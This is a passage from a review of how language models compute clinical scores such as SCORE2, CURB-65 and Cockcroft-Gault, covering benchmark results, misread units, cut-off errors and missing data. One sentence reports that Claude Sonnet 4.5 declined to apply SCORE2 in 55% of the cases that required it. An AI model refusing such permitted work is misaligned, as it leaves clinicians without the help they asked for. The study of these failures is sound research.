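The estimate for recall is the best supported of the three, but it depends heavily on the model. GLM-4.7, a related model, rose from 36.0% to 85.5% on a sample of 275 cases, a gain of almost 50 points. Krohn-Grimberghe suspects that the two baselines differ because GLM-4.6V ran Python code for some of its calculations. Both models had access to Python, and he neither told them to use it nor prevented them from doing so. If he is right, GLM-4.6V's baseline of 51.9% overstates its accuracy without Python. The specification also defines the inputs,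 so part of the gain may come from reading the notes better, as it did for Wang and colleagues.

The evidence for the split between arithmetic and extraction is much weaker. GPT-5.2-Thinking is better than GLM-4.6V at both reading and arithmetic, and nobody classified GLM-4.6V's mistakes in the 140 cases that GPT-5.2-Thinking then got right. Krohn-Grimberghe himself describes GLM-4.6V's remaining errors as mostly a mixture of extraction failures and imprecise arithmetic. Excluding only the 19 benchmark faults leaves 179 errors, or 16% of the cases, and misreading could account for any share of them. An estimate of 3 to 5 points may be fair for GPT-5.2-Thinking, but it is probably too low for the GLM models.

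His example of an arithmetic failure is also fairly minor. GLM-4.7, working without tools, computed 0.9938 to the power 53 as 0.7246 instead of 0.7192. This 0.7% error is well within the 5% tolerance unless other slips add to it. His example of a reading failure is far more serious. A 51-year-old man's note gave a creatinine of 1.0 from an outpatient visit and 2.0 from an emergency admission six days later. The question required the admission value, but GLM-4.7 used the earlier one, which gives a creatinine clearance of 60.6 mL/min instead of 30.3.

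Krohn-Grimberghe puts the highest achievable score at 95–97%. This estimate assumes that GPT-5.2-Thinking would solve all 902 cases that GLM-4.6V solved, although he never tested it on them. The assumption is reasonable for most of the cases, but a stronger model can fail cases that a weaker one solved, sometimes by luck.

### Near-perfect reading and the wrong risk category

Ferreira Santos and colleagues tested a single calculator in more depth. SCORE2 estimates a person's risk of a first heart attack, stroke or similar event within ten years. The European Society of Cardiology (ESC) recommends it for deciding how intensively to treat risk factors such as blood pressure and cholesterol. Its inputs are age, sex, smoking status, systolic blood pressure, total cholesterol and HDL cholesterol. The ESC's cut-offs, which vary with age, then classify the patient's risk as low-to-moderate, high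 or very high. Patients with certain conditions, such as existing disease of the arteries, are assigned a category without the calculation.

A senior cardiologist wrote 30 vignettes of 100 to 200 words in Portuguese and translated them into English. Twenty of the patients were eligible for SCORE2 and ten had an exempting condition. Three other cardiologists agreed on the reference answers. Eleven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read each vignette in both languages and had to extract the risk factors, decide whether SCORE2 applied, estimate the risk and choose a category. The prompt deliberately left out the SCORE2 formula, the cut-offs and the details of the exceptions, so the models had to recall them.

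#### How well the models read the vignettes

The researchers measured extraction with F1, which combines precision and recall as follows:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A model with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.5 has an F1 of 0.67, lower than the simple average of 0.75, so high precision cannot make up for poor recall. On 12 traditional risk factors, all 11 models scored between 0.97 and 0.99. The six SCORE2 inputs were as easy to extract, and the lowest-scoring, smoking status, averaged 0.94.

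The models did much worse on "risk modifiers", further facts that can lead a doctor to adjust the estimate, with F1 ranging from 0.58 to 0.82. Average F1 was 0.32 for family history of early heart disease and 0.45 for obesity. Only one of the 30 patients had such a family history and two were obese, so a few false positives would sharply lower both scores. The overall gap is still consistent with other extraction tests, in which models did better on stated numbers than on facts that need interpretation.

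#### How often they chose the right category

For the categories, the researchers used a quadratic-weighted kappa, which compares a rater's disagreement with the reference to the disagreement one would expect by chance:

κ = 1 − (observed penalty ÷ penalty expected by chance)

The penalty for each patient is the square of the distance between the two categories. Choosing "high" for a very-high-risk patient gives a penalty of 1, and choosing "low-to-moderate" gives a penalty of 4. The chance penalty is what the rater would get on average if the same answers were randomly assigned to the patients. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 both chose the right category 58% of the time, but GPT-5 had a kappa of 0.68 and Llama 3.3 only 0.45, largely because 8.5% of Llama's answers were wrong by two categories and none of GPT-5's were.

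GPT-4o had the best agreement, at 0.69, and GPT-5 Nano the worst, at 0.40. Ten of the 11 models underestimated a patient's category more often than they overestimated it. GPT-4o put patients in too low a category in 25% of its answers and too high a category in 8%. Every model's numerical estimates were also below the reference on average, and the average error ranged from 1.2 to 3.2 percentage points. For patients aged 50 to 69, the guideline's high-risk band runs from 5% to just under 10%, so an underestimate of that size can easily move someone into a lower category and make preventive treatment seem less urgent than it is.

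Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the exception, with 27% of its answers too high and 10% too low. It also declined to apply SCORE2 in 55% of the cases that required it, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Grok-3 and GPT-5 Nano never did. The models less often applied SCORE2 to exempt patients, and only Gemini 2.0 Flash did so often, in 15% of exempt cases.

#### Recalculating the score in a spreadsheet

To find the source of the errors, the researchers took the values that each model had extracted for the 20 eligible patients, computed SCORE2 in a spreadsheet and applied the cut-offs. The models' own categories had kappas from 0.15 (GPT-5 Nano) to 0.61 (GPT-4o). After the recalculation, every model's kappa was between 0.85 and 0.90, with GPT-5 Nano at 0.87 and GPT-4o at 0.90.

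This is good evidence that reading was not the main problem in these vignettes. Six models ended at exactly 0.90, which suggests that the remaining disagreements came from the same few patients, perhaps those on whom the cardiologists and the spreadsheet would have differed even with perfect inputs. With only 20 patients, the estimates are imprecise, and the confidence interval for those six models runs from 0.70 to 1.00.

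The recalculation does not show whether the models had forgotten the SCORE2 formula or remembered it and made arithmetic mistakes, because the spreadsheet replaced both steps. It also applied the cut-offs for the risk categories, which the models often misapplied. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Grok-3 gave a numerical risk for all 40 eligible readings (20 patients in two languages), but their category contradicted their own number in 25%, 22.5% and 32.5% of readings, respectively. Across all 11 models, agreement between number and category ranged from 37.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 85.7% for GPT-5. The lowest figure is doubtful because it counts 40 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave only 18 numerical estimates for eligible patients.

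#### Comparison with clinicians

Eight doctors (three specialists in family medicine, three in internal medicine and two in cardiology) also classified the 30 Portuguese vignettes. Their individual kappas varied widely, from 0.15 to 0.93. Eight of the 11 models reached or exceeded the doctors' pooled kappa of 0.52, but its confidence interval (0.28 to 0.67) overlaps with that of every model. No doctor was ever wrong by two categories, while six of the models were, including at least three of the eight that matched or exceeded the doctors' pooled kappa. GPT-5 Nano made such errors in 13% of its answers.

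### Why the studies reach different answers

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how much help the models had. In 2024, GPT-4 had neither formulas nor code, and rule errors were the most common. The models in the SCORE2 study had to recall a long equation with separate coefficients for men and women, and they failed at some point between recalling it and applying the cut-offs. Llama 3.1-8B had both formulas and code in its best condition, and most of its remaining errors came from reading the note. In Zhong and colleagues' system, which also had both, a little over half of the wrong answers involved a wrong input. Each study identifies the largest problem that remained with the help its models had, so a claim that "extraction is solved" or "arithmetic is the bottleneck" holds only for the setup tested.

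The kind of input also matters. All six SCORE2 inputs are either measurements or simple facts that a vignette usually states outright, whereas many rule-based calculators ask about symptoms, past illnesses and their timing. In Wang and colleagues' results, GPT-4o scored 64% on equations with formulas and code and 54% with a single worked example. On rule-based scores, it did better with the example (62%) than with formulas and code (51%). Unlike a formula, a worked example shows how someone turned the words of a note into points.

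On MedCalc-Bench, note length is a poor predictor of reading errors. Ming and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to write each calculation as a short program, so that its training covered the rules and code did the arithmetic. The table lists the model's accuracy alongside the average note length and number of inputs in the original benchmark.

| Type of calculator | Words per note | Inputs | Accuracy |
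|---|---|---|---|
| Physical measurements | 419 | 2.0 | 99.6% |
| Laboratory values | 891 | 3.6 | 76.4% |
| Diagnosis | 626 | 5.3 | 46.7% |
| Dose conversion | 31 | 4.0 | 45.0% |
| Pregnancy dates | 25 | 2.0 | 33.3% |
| Risk scores | 422 | 11.5 | 23.2% |
| Severity scores | 263 | 7.7 | 18.8% |

The laboratory calculators have the longest notes and the second-highest accuracy. The date calculators have the shortest notes, and the model answered two-thirds of those questions wrong. Risk scores and physical measurements have notes of almost the same length, but accuracy on them differs by 76 percentage points.

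The number of inputs explains part of that gap. If every wrong answer came from a misread input and the misreadings were independent, the model would have read about 93% of laboratory inputs correctly, 88% of the inputs to risk scores and 80% of those to severity scores. These percentages are much closer together than the accuracies in the table. The remaining differences are consistent with criteria being harder to read than measurements, but the benchmark also requires rule-based scores to match exactly while allowing laboratory results a 5% margin. The assumption that every error is a misreading clearly fails for dates and dose conversions, where the inputs are few and easy to find. In Zhong and colleagues' system, the steroid conversion and gestational age calculators likewise failed mainly after the inputs had been extracted correctly, unlike the Wells, Charlson and HEART scores.

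None of these averages exceeds 900 words, so length could still matter in longer documents. *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores* (2026) argues that the vignettes and concise case reports used in earlier research lack the complexity and noise of multi-page discharge letters and imaging reports. The SCORE2 vignettes are especially easy to read by that standard, because a cardiologist wrote each one to include the calculator's inputs and three others checked it for completeness and clarity.

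Some scores are also harder to compute than others. *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring* (2026) tested 17 models on the diagnosis lists of 200 patients at a German orthopaedic centre. The Charlson index only requires adding a few small whole numbers, and computation errors were rare. Gaps in knowledge caused between 42% and 58% of the discrepancies, and lists too incomplete to classify caused another 22–32%. This is almost the reverse of the SCORE2 result, as one would expect when the arithmetic is trivial and the difficulty lies in knowing which diagnoses count and for how much.

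A model can also reach the correct result despite misreading the record, so scoring only the result can overstate how well it reads. Ming and colleagues gave models synthetic intensive-care records and asked how many measurements met a given threshold. OpenAI's o3 gave the right count 99.1% of the time but extracted only 90.1% of the relevant entries correctly.

### Models from 2026

The four main studies of where errors arise used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models are better at both mathematics and recall, but there is still little evidence on how much this changes the share of errors from each step. Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5.5, a 2026 OpenAI model, write programs for all 55 MedCalc-Bench calculators without looking up the rules or correcting its code after trial runs. Given the correct inputs, these programs gave the right answer in 74% of cases. A computer did the arithmetic,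 so the other 26% must come from misremembered rules, coding mistakes or mismatches with the benchmark's conventions. Recall therefore probably remains a weakness, even in a model that can write working code for every calculator.

The most recent figures on reading come from a different task, Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, which tests how well models combine information from long, fragmented medical records of the kind insurance reviewers use. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest pass rate, at 43.9%, followed by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 41.7%. Combining evidence across many documents is harder than filling in six fields from a 200-word vignette, so these rates do not predict how often a current model would misread a calculator's inputs. However, they suggest that extraction in the SCORE2 study was near-perfect in large part because the vignettes were short.

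## Units and cut-offs: how a correctly read number gives a wrong score

A model can copy every digit of a blood test correctly and still return the wrong score. It may mistake the unit the laboratory used, or put the number on the wrong side of a cut-off. Someone checking the model's work can easily miss either mistake, because the digits in the list of inputs match those in the note.

### Why laboratories use different units

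A laboratory can report the amount of a substance in the blood by mass, usually in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), or by number of molecules, in millimoles or micromoles per litre (mmol/L or µmol/L). International bodies have recommended the molar units since the 1960s. The aim, according to the *National recommendations of the Croatian society of medical biochemistry and laboratory medicine*, was to show more clearly how the quantities of different molecules relate to one another. *A Protocol for the Conversion of Clinical Laboratory data* (Lehmann, Worth and Zinder, 1989) reported that the United Kingdom, Scandinavia and Australia had largely changed to molar units, while Italy was at 20% and Germany at 5%. Canada converted in 1982, and the United States was still planning to.

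Both systems of units remain in use. *Prompting Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Clinical Prediction* (2024) used an American dataset with glucose in mg/dL and a Chinese one with glucose in mmol/L.

Converting mmol/L to mg/dL means multiplying by a factor that differs between substances, because a mole of a heavy molecule weighs more than a mole of a light one. *Automatic detection and resolution of measurement-unit conflicts in aggregated data* uses factors of 88.57 for triglycerides and 38.67 for HDL cholesterol. A program therefore needs the name of the substance as well as the two units.

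Clinicians often omit units from notes because their colleagues know which ones the hospital uses. A model has to infer the unit, and its inferences vary. *ChatGPT and reference intervals* collected 726,000 answers about normal ranges from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For 75 of the tests, the units matched in fewer than 80% of answers, although some mismatches were only spelling differences, such as "liter" and "litre".

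### Misread units, skipped conversions and reversed conversions

Each input to a formula must be in a specific unit. The Cockcroft-Gault equation, for example, uses weight in kilograms and creatinine in mg/dL. If a note gives a weight of 106 lb, a model can misread the unit and record 106 kg. It can also record 106 lb correctly but then enter 106 into the formula unconverted, or multiply by 2.2 instead of dividing. Programmers also reverse conversions, as happened in MedCalc-Bench's own code for an insulin resistance formula.

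The table applies these errors to the 87-year-old man from the first section, who weighs 48 kg (106 lb) and has a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL (124 µmol/L). Each error affects only one input, and the formula uses his actual weight.

| Error | Weight used | Clearance (mL/min) | Creatinine used | Clearance (mL/min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 kg | 25.2 | 1.4 mg/dL | 25.2 |
| Unit misread | 106 kg | 55.7 | 124 mg/dL | 0.3 |
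| Conversion skipped | 106 kg | 55.7 | 124 mg/dL | 0.3 |
| Conversion reversed | 234 kg | 122.9 | 10,962 mg/dL | 0.003 |

Misreading a unit and skipping a conversion give the same wrong result but need different remedies. Code that converts units automatically prevents skipped conversions, provided the model passes on the unit with the number, as in Zhong and colleagues' system. It cannot correct a misread unit, because a weight in pounds that the model has labelled "106 kg" will not be converted. Converting in the wrong direction makes the input wrong by the square of the conversion factor, so a weight recorded in pounds comes out almost five times too high, compared with 2.2 times when the conversion is skipped.

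### Loud and quiet errors

Anyone would question a creatinine clearance of 0.3 mL/min. An incorrect clearance of 55.7 mL/min is harder to notice because it looks ordinary for a man of 87, even though it is more than double the true figure.

A unit error is harder to notice when the two units' usual ranges overlap. A creatinine of 124 is common in µmol/L but impossible in mg/dL. A weight of 106 is common in both pounds and kilograms, so the error can't be seen from the number alone, though the other inputs might reveal it. A man who is 163 cm tall and weighs 106 pounds has a body mass index of 18, but reading his weight as kilograms gives 40. A program that checked the index would catch the error, as would a nurse who had seen him.

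Conventions for choosing the weight can make the mistake harder to notice. The question in Zhong and colleagues' case required an adjusted weight if the patient was heavier than his ideal weight. The usual adjustment adds 40% of the excess to the ideal weight, which turns 106 kg into 78.2 kg and gives a clearance of 41.1. This is closer to the correct value than 55.7, but still 63% too high.

Rule-based calculators can hide even a large unit error, because they reduce each input to a point or no point. The Revised Cardiac Risk Index, which estimates the risk of heart complications after surgery, gives one point for a creatinine above 2 mg/dL. This man's creatinine is 1.4 mg/dL, so he should get no point, but if a model reads 124 µmol/L as 124 mg/dL, he gets one. His total is then one point too high but still looks plausible. An equation would turn the same misread value into an obviously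 absurd result.

Errors that are easy to miss can also persist for some time in laboratory work that involves no language model. *24-hour urinary total protein quantitative detection for pregnant women* describes a failed unit conversion in a pregnant woman's urine protein result. Laboratory staff took a week to raise the suspect result with their quality supervisor.

### Pairs that are easy to confuse

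*Critical Decision Thresholds for Urgent Physician Notification of Point-of-Care Testing Results* gives the conversion factors used below for glucose and bilirubin. The Croatian *National recommendations for blood collection, processing, performance and reporting of results* gives the factor for D-dimer, a protein fragment whose level rises when the body breaks down a blood clot. The factors for urea follow from its molar mass, and the rest only change the metric prefix.

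| Test | Conversion | Where the danger lies |
|---|---|---|
| Urea and urea nitrogen | 1 mmol/L of urea = 6.0 mg/dL of urea = 2.8 mg/dL of urea nitrogen | Both can be in mg/dL, so the unit does not tell them apart |
| Glucose | mg/dL × 0.0555 = mmol/L | 25 is dangerously low in mg/dL and dangerously high in mmol/L |
| Bilirubin | mg/dL × 17.1 = µmol/L | 17 is normal in µmol/L and means severe jaundice in mg/dL |
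| Albumin | g/dL × 10 = g/L | Any living patient's value in g/L is far above a cut-off of 3.5 g/dL |
| Troponin | ng/mL × 1,000 = ng/L | The result and the laboratory's upper limit may be in different units |
| D-dimer | D-dimer units × 2 ≈ fibrinogen-equivalent units | Both can be in mg/L, and some test kits do not state which they use |

A model can read the number and unit of a blood result correctly and still confuse urea with urea nitrogen. American laboratories report urea nitrogen, which counts only the nitrogen in urea, a little under half its mass. A urea of 30 mg/dL is 5 mmol/L, which is normal, but a urea nitrogen of 30 mg/dL corresponds to a urea of 10.7 mmol/L, which is raised.

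D-dimer is probably the most confusing test in the table. *Laboratory-Reported Normal Value Ranges Should Not Be Used* found six units among 82 laboratories. Some are equivalent, such as 1 µg/mL and 1 mg/L, but that still leaves four numerical scales. Doctors use the test to rule out clots, often with a cut-off that rises with age. For patients over 50, the cut-off is commonly their age times 10 µg/L in fibrinogen-equivalent units, or 0.8 mg/L at age 80. If an 80-year-old's result is 0.6 mg/L in D-dimer units, it is about 1.2 mg/L in fibrinogen-equivalent units, which is above the cut-off. A model that ignores the type of unit would compare 0.6 with 0.8 and rule out a clot.

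Published rules contain unit errors too. *Standardization of D‐dimer reporting in the COVID‐19 era* prints the age-adjusted cut-off as "Age × 10 mg/L", apparently in place of µg/L. For an 80-year-old, the cut-off would then be 800 mg/L, whereas the laboratories in *D-Dimer in Acute Mesenteric Venous Thrombosis* mostly set the upper limit of normal at 0.45 or 0.5 mg/L. A system that retrieved its rule from that article would call practically every patient negative, even if it converted their results correctly.

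### How often models get units wrong

The best count of unit errors comes from Wang and colleagues, whose table of error types appeared in the previous section. Without help, Llama 3.1-8B made 204 unit conversion errors on roughly 600 equation questions. Code alone removed about a tenth of them, and retrieved formulas alone removed almost half. The formulas therefore did more, although Wang and colleagues credit code with reducing unit errors. Code can divide by 88.4 without a mistake, but the model must first include that step, and it is more likely to do so when the formula states the expected unit.

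Unit errors made up about 8% of all the errors that Wang and colleagues recorded, both with no help and with both kinds of help. But this category overlaps with wrongly extracted values, because treating µmol/L as mg/dL is included in the definition of a wrongly extracted value and in the example of a unit conversion error. The language model that sorted the errors could therefore put the same mistake in either category or both. The researchers published its agreement with experts for six of the eight error types, but not for unit conversion.

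Other studies give less detail about conversion errors. *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025) groups them with bad formatting and non-standard dates under "other errors". In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn’t Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe admits he forgot to include guidance on unit conversion in his prompts and noticed only when he looked at the cases GPT-5.2-Thinking got wrong. Some of the errors he attributes to extraction or arithmetic may therefore be conversion errors that a line of instruction would have prevented.

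When the unit is missing, the safest response is often to ask for it. *Advice for Diabetes Self-Management by ChatGPT Models* (Hussain and Grundy, 2025) reports how three OpenAI models answered the question "My blood sugar is 25, what should I do?" GPT-4 assumed mg/dL and described life-threatening low blood sugar. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini assumed mmol/L and described dangerously high blood sugar, since 25 mmol/L is 450 mg/dL. None of the models asked for the unit, although the two emergencies call for opposite treatments.

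A missing unit does not always matter. *Assessing the accuracy and quality of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot-generated responses* criticises ChatGPT for assuming that a creatinine of "2.3" was in mg/dL when recommending an antibiotic dose. The assumption was safe, because no patient has a creatinine of 2.3 µmol/L. A system that asked about every missing unit would soon annoy its users. It would do better to ask only when either unit is possible, as with a glucose of 25 (mg/dL or mmol/L) or a weight of 106 (kg or lb).

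### Cut-offs as steps

An equation passes on an input error in proportion. If creatinine is 2% too high, the Cockcroft-Gault result is about 2% too low for every patient. A cut-off works differently. For an input x and a cut-off c, a typical rule is

points = 1 if x > c, and 0 otherwise

An error changes the score only if the cut-off lies between the true value and the value the model used. If it does, the patient gains or loses the full point, no matter how small the error.

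Developers of scoring systems tend to see numeric thresholds as a strength. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) describes them as robust to moderate measurement noise and easy to use at the bedside. They are robust for most patients, whose values are well away from any cut-off, but a small error can change the score of a patient close to one. When a value is exactly on the cut-off, the score depends on whether the rule is inclusive ("30 or more") or exclusive ("more than 30"). Such values are more common than one might expect, because staff often round blood pressures to the nearest ten and many rules have a cut-off at a round number.

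### CURB-65 and a urea nitrogen of 20

CURB-65 estimates the risk of death from pneumonia. It gives one point each for confusion, raised urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. In the rule as first published in 2003, some cut-offs include the boundary value and others exclude it. Urea must be above 7 mmol/L and systolic pressure below 90 to count, so a reading of exactly 7 or 90 earns no point. A respiratory rate of exactly 30, a diastolic pressure of exactly 60 and an age of exactly 65 all count.

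The original urea cut-off is given only in mmol/L. Seven mmol/L of urea corresponds to 19.6 mg/dL of urea nitrogen, which people who adapt the rule for American laboratories usually round to "over 19" or "over 20". A 70-year-old with a urea nitrogen of exactly 20 mg/dL has a urea of 7.14 mmol/L, which is above 7. If the patient meets only the age and urea criteria, the correct score is 2. Using "over 19" also gives 2, but using "over 20" gives 1. Under the guidance for the score, a patient with a 1 would be sent home, while hospital would be considered for a patient with a 2.

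If the laboratory reports whole numbers, "over 19" agrees with the original cut-off of 19.6 for every patient, while "over 20" misclassifies patients at exactly 20. If it reports decimals, "over 19" also misclassifies patients with results between 19 and 19.6. Krohn-Grimberghe lists "over 19" among the errors in MedCalc-Bench's code and changes it to "over 20", which makes the code less accurate for whole-number results, judged by the original cut-off.

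The other cut-offs also change when authors restate the rule. The table compares the original with the versions in a card for Canadian family doctors, CFPC's *CURB-65 Pneumonia Predictive Tool* (2012), and in two studies of pneumonia patients, *Six underlying health conditions strongly influence mortality based on pneumonia severity* and *Correlation of Pneumonia Severity Index and CURB-65 Score with Neutrophil/Lymphocyte Ratio*. The last column gives each version's score for an invented patient with a value on or near every cut-off. The patient is 65 and not confused, with a respiratory rate of 30, a blood pressure of 90/60 and a urea nitrogen of 20 mg/dL.

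| Version | Urea | Respiratory rate | Systolic | Diastolic | Age | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2003) | > 7 mmol/L | ≥ 30 | < 90 | ≤ 60 | ≥ 65 | 4 |
| CFPC | > 7 mmol/L | ≥ 30 | ≤ 90 | ≤ 60 | ≥ 65 | 4 |
| *Six underlying health conditions strongly influence mortality based on pneumonia severity* | ≥ 7 mmol/L | > 30 | < 90 | ≤ 60 | ≥ 65 | 3 |
| *Correlation of Pneumonia Severity Index and CURB-65 Score with Neutrophil/Lymphocyte Ratio* | > 7 mmol/L, or urea nitrogen > 20 mg/dL | > 30 | < 90 | < 60 | > 65 | 0 |

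The patient is contrived, and the two studies may have applied the original cut-offs but described them loosely. (A reader who first converted the urea nitrogen to mmol/L would get 1 for the last score.) But a language model learns its rules from texts like these, which probably include several versions of CURB-65. A model that gives no point for a respiratory rate of 30 may be accurately reproducing a published version.

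A prompt or program can avoid much of this risk by stating each cut-off in the original rule's unit, with its comparison sign. The model or program then converts the patient's value to that unit and leaves the cut-off unchanged. For example, it converts a urea nitrogen of 20 mg/dL to 7.14 mmol/L and compares that with the cut-off of 7 mmol/L, which avoids having to convert the cut-off to 19.6 mg/dL and round it.

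### Experiments with units and cut-offs

*How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can apply thresholds to numbers they read correctly. It uses the vital signs of 200 emergency patients, with up to 50 sets of readings each, and presents the same values as structured data, in a fixed sentence, and in wording from real patient notes. Seventeen models had to read out a value, do a calculation, find the time of a particular reading (such as the first above a threshold), or count the readings that met a condition. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the models.

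| Task | GPT-5, structured data | GPT-5, note wording | GPT-4.1 mini, structured data | GPT-4.1 mini, note wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a value | 100 | 98.8 | 100 | 96.3 |
| Calculation | 97.3 | 93.5 | 96.7 | 92.5 |
| Finding a reading by comparison | 86.7 | 72.2 | 95.3 | 83.0 |
| Counting readings | 78.6 | 62.2 | 82.6 | 71.6 |

Both models could read almost any single value, but they made many more mistakes when comparing values with each other or with a threshold. The figures overstate the risk for a single cut-off, because one question can involve dozens of comparisons. A model that judged 98% of readings correctly would judge 20 readings without error only about two-thirds of the time.

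Nearly all the models did worst when they had to find the first reading below a threshold. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is hard because a model must track both time and direction. But finding the first reading above a threshold also requires tracking both and was usually easier, so "below" seems to add some difficulty of its own. CURB-65 has cut-offs in both directions, with points for high urea and for low blood pressure.

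To see what made the note wording harder, the team changed one feature of the fixed sentence at a time and repeated the counting task. Removing the units or abbreviating the names of the measurements lowered accuracy, and doing both lowered it further. Changing the order or the punctuation made almost no difference. The test required no unit conversion, and a clinician would understand "BP 120/70" without "mmHg". The units seem to have helped the models match each number to the right measurement. Leaving them out of a note can therefore cause errors even where everyone uses the same unit.

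Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, did vary the units, though with lengths and masses instead of blood tests. They asked small open models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger, and measured how close the two quantities were by

margin = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂

where r is the number, s is the size of its unit and the logarithms are to base 10. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the margin is −0.04. The models did well when the margin was large in either direction and much worse as it approached zero. Questions that mixed metric and imperial units, such as kilograms and pounds, tended to be harder than those within one system.

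The researchers then looked for what best predicted the preferences of one model, Qwen3-4B, on metric lengths. When one length was at most 1.6 times the other (a margin of 0.2 or less), the true difference in size explained only 2% of the variation, while two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76%. The model seems to have weighed these cues against each other instead of converting both lengths to the same unit. That works for 3 km and 40 cm but not for lengths that are nearly equal. A urea nitrogen of 20 mg/dL and a cut-off of 7 mmol/L are also very close, with a margin of 0.009.

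These models had 4 to 32 billion parameters and had to answer without writing out any steps. A larger model that writes out the conversion first, or uses code for it, should do much better. The result is a good reason not to let a model judge a borderline value without written steps or code. Neither team ran the most direct test, which would be to convert the laboratory values in a patient note to the other unit system and measure how often the clinical score changed.

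### What a 5% tolerance hides

The 5% margin that MedCalc-Bench allows on most equations is reasonable for rounding, but it does not depend on how close the true value is to a cut-off. For example, a drug may need a lower dose when creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min. If a patient's true clearance is 29.6 and the model answers 31, the answer is 4.7% too high, so the benchmark marks it correct even though it wrongly places the patient above the cut-off. The same can happen with any true value between about 28.6 and 31.6.

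Few patients fall in such a narrow band, and most accepted answers are off by much less than 5%. But the published accuracy does not show how many accepted answers fall on the wrong side of a limit, or whether the model then applies the limit correctly. In the SCORE2 study, several models chose a risk category that did not match their own number.

A very strict tolerance, such as the 0.005 that Wang and colleagues set, can instead mark a correct answer wrong. If the 87-year-old man's note gave his creatinine as 124 µmol/L, a correct conversion would yield 1.403 mg/dL and a clearance of 25.19 mL/min. The reference answer, calculated from a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL, is 25.24 mL/min. Read literally, the tolerance would fail the model over this difference, which could not affect any dose.

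A benchmark could avoid both faults by also checking whether the answer falls on the same side of the relevant limit as the reference answer. A program has to compare the result with the limit before rounding, because a clearance of 29.6 is below a limit of 30 but rounds to 30.

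## Missing, conflicting and dated information, and when to give no score

A note may contain two creatinine results from different days, or none. The calculator may not suit the patient, or hospitals may be using two versions of its rule at once. In each case, someone has to choose a value or a rule, or decide that the note does not support a score, because careful reading and correct arithmetic cannot settle the matter.

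### Which moment the score describes

Case reports often follow a patient for weeks or months, but most calculators take one value for each input. The physicians who recalculated MedCalc-Bench scores for Ye and colleagues found that the questions rarely specify whether to score the patient at arrival, at the worst point of the illness or at discharge.

One note in the benchmark describes a 58-year-old man with diabetes and abnormal blood fats who came to an emergency department with upper abdominal pain and breathlessness. His troponin was 0.07 ng/mL, 1.4 times the upper limit of normal. Six hours later it was 4.28 ng/mL, more than 80 times the limit, and a later scan showed disease in three coronary arteries. The HEART score is for chest pain, so it would not strictly apply to him, but its rules show how much a score can depend on the time point chosen for the calculation.

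| Part of the HEART score | On arrival | With everything known by discharge |
|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiogram (nonspecific changes) | 1 | 1 |
| Age (58) | 1 | 1 |
| Risk factors | 1 (diabetes, blood fats) | 2 (known disease of the arteries) |
| Troponin | 1 | 2 |
| **Total before the history is scored** | **4** | **6** |

A moderately suspicious history would add one point and make the totals 5 and 7. The high-risk band starts at 7.

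The purpose of a score often determines which date's values to use. Emergency doctors use HEART to decide whether to admit someone, so the score should use what they knew at the time. A drug dose for today needs today's creatinine. Some rules also set a time window. The Glasgow-Imrie score for pancreatitis uses results from the first 48 hours, and LACE counts emergency visits over six months. Where neither the purpose nor the rule determines the date, the question given to the model has to specify it. In the corrected MedCalc-Bench that Zhong and colleagues used, a HEART question specifies the score "at first admission, before treatment".

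Models also use values from the wrong time even when the question is clear. GLM-4.7, for example, used an outpatient creatinine instead of the admission value. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn’t Measure What You Think* lists values from the wrong admission among the three main causes of error when models work without the formula. If the model records a date with each value, a reader can at least see which measurement it used.

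### A finding that the note does not mention

Many scoring rules allow only two outcomes for a criterion. Khandekar and colleagues describe one part of HEART as giving two points if the electrocardiogram shows significant ST elevation (a sign of heart damage) and "zero points otherwise". A patient who never had the test therefore scores zero, as does one with a normal electrocardiogram. Zhong and colleagues' extraction prompt has a similar gap. It uses "null" only for missing required values, so it has no separate value for a yes-or-no criterion that the note doesn't mention.

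There is good reason to treat anything the note doesn't mention as absent, because clinicians do not list every symptom a patient lacks. A model that required an explicit denial of each one could complete very few scores. The assumption is fairly safe for a striking finding that the writer would have looked for, such as coughing up blood in a patient with a suspected lung clot. It is much less safe for anything that someone has to measure or ask about, such as urea or a family history.

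Most criteria add points, so a wrong "no" nearly always makes the patient seem less ill. This error is most dangerous in rules used to rule out a disease. Doctors use the PERC rule, for example, to rule out a lung clot without further tests when all eight of its criteria are reassuring. If a model counts every blank as reassuring, it will most easily rule out a clot in the patients whose notes are least complete.

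Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, measured the effect of treating missing findings as normal, using 1,200 invented emergency patients and six calculators, including HEART, CURB-65 and Cockcroft-Gault. Each note left out about a quarter to a third of the inputs, and half the notes did not contain enough information to determine the patient's risk category. A system that did this chose the right category for 91.2% of patients and too low a category for 8.5%, so almost all its errors were in the unsafe direction. The assumption often worked because the missing findings usually were normal, and the overall accuracy therefore makes it look safer than it is. In another test, with perfect extraction, accuracy fell from 96.4% when notes omitted a tenth of the inputs to 82.4% when they omitted half.

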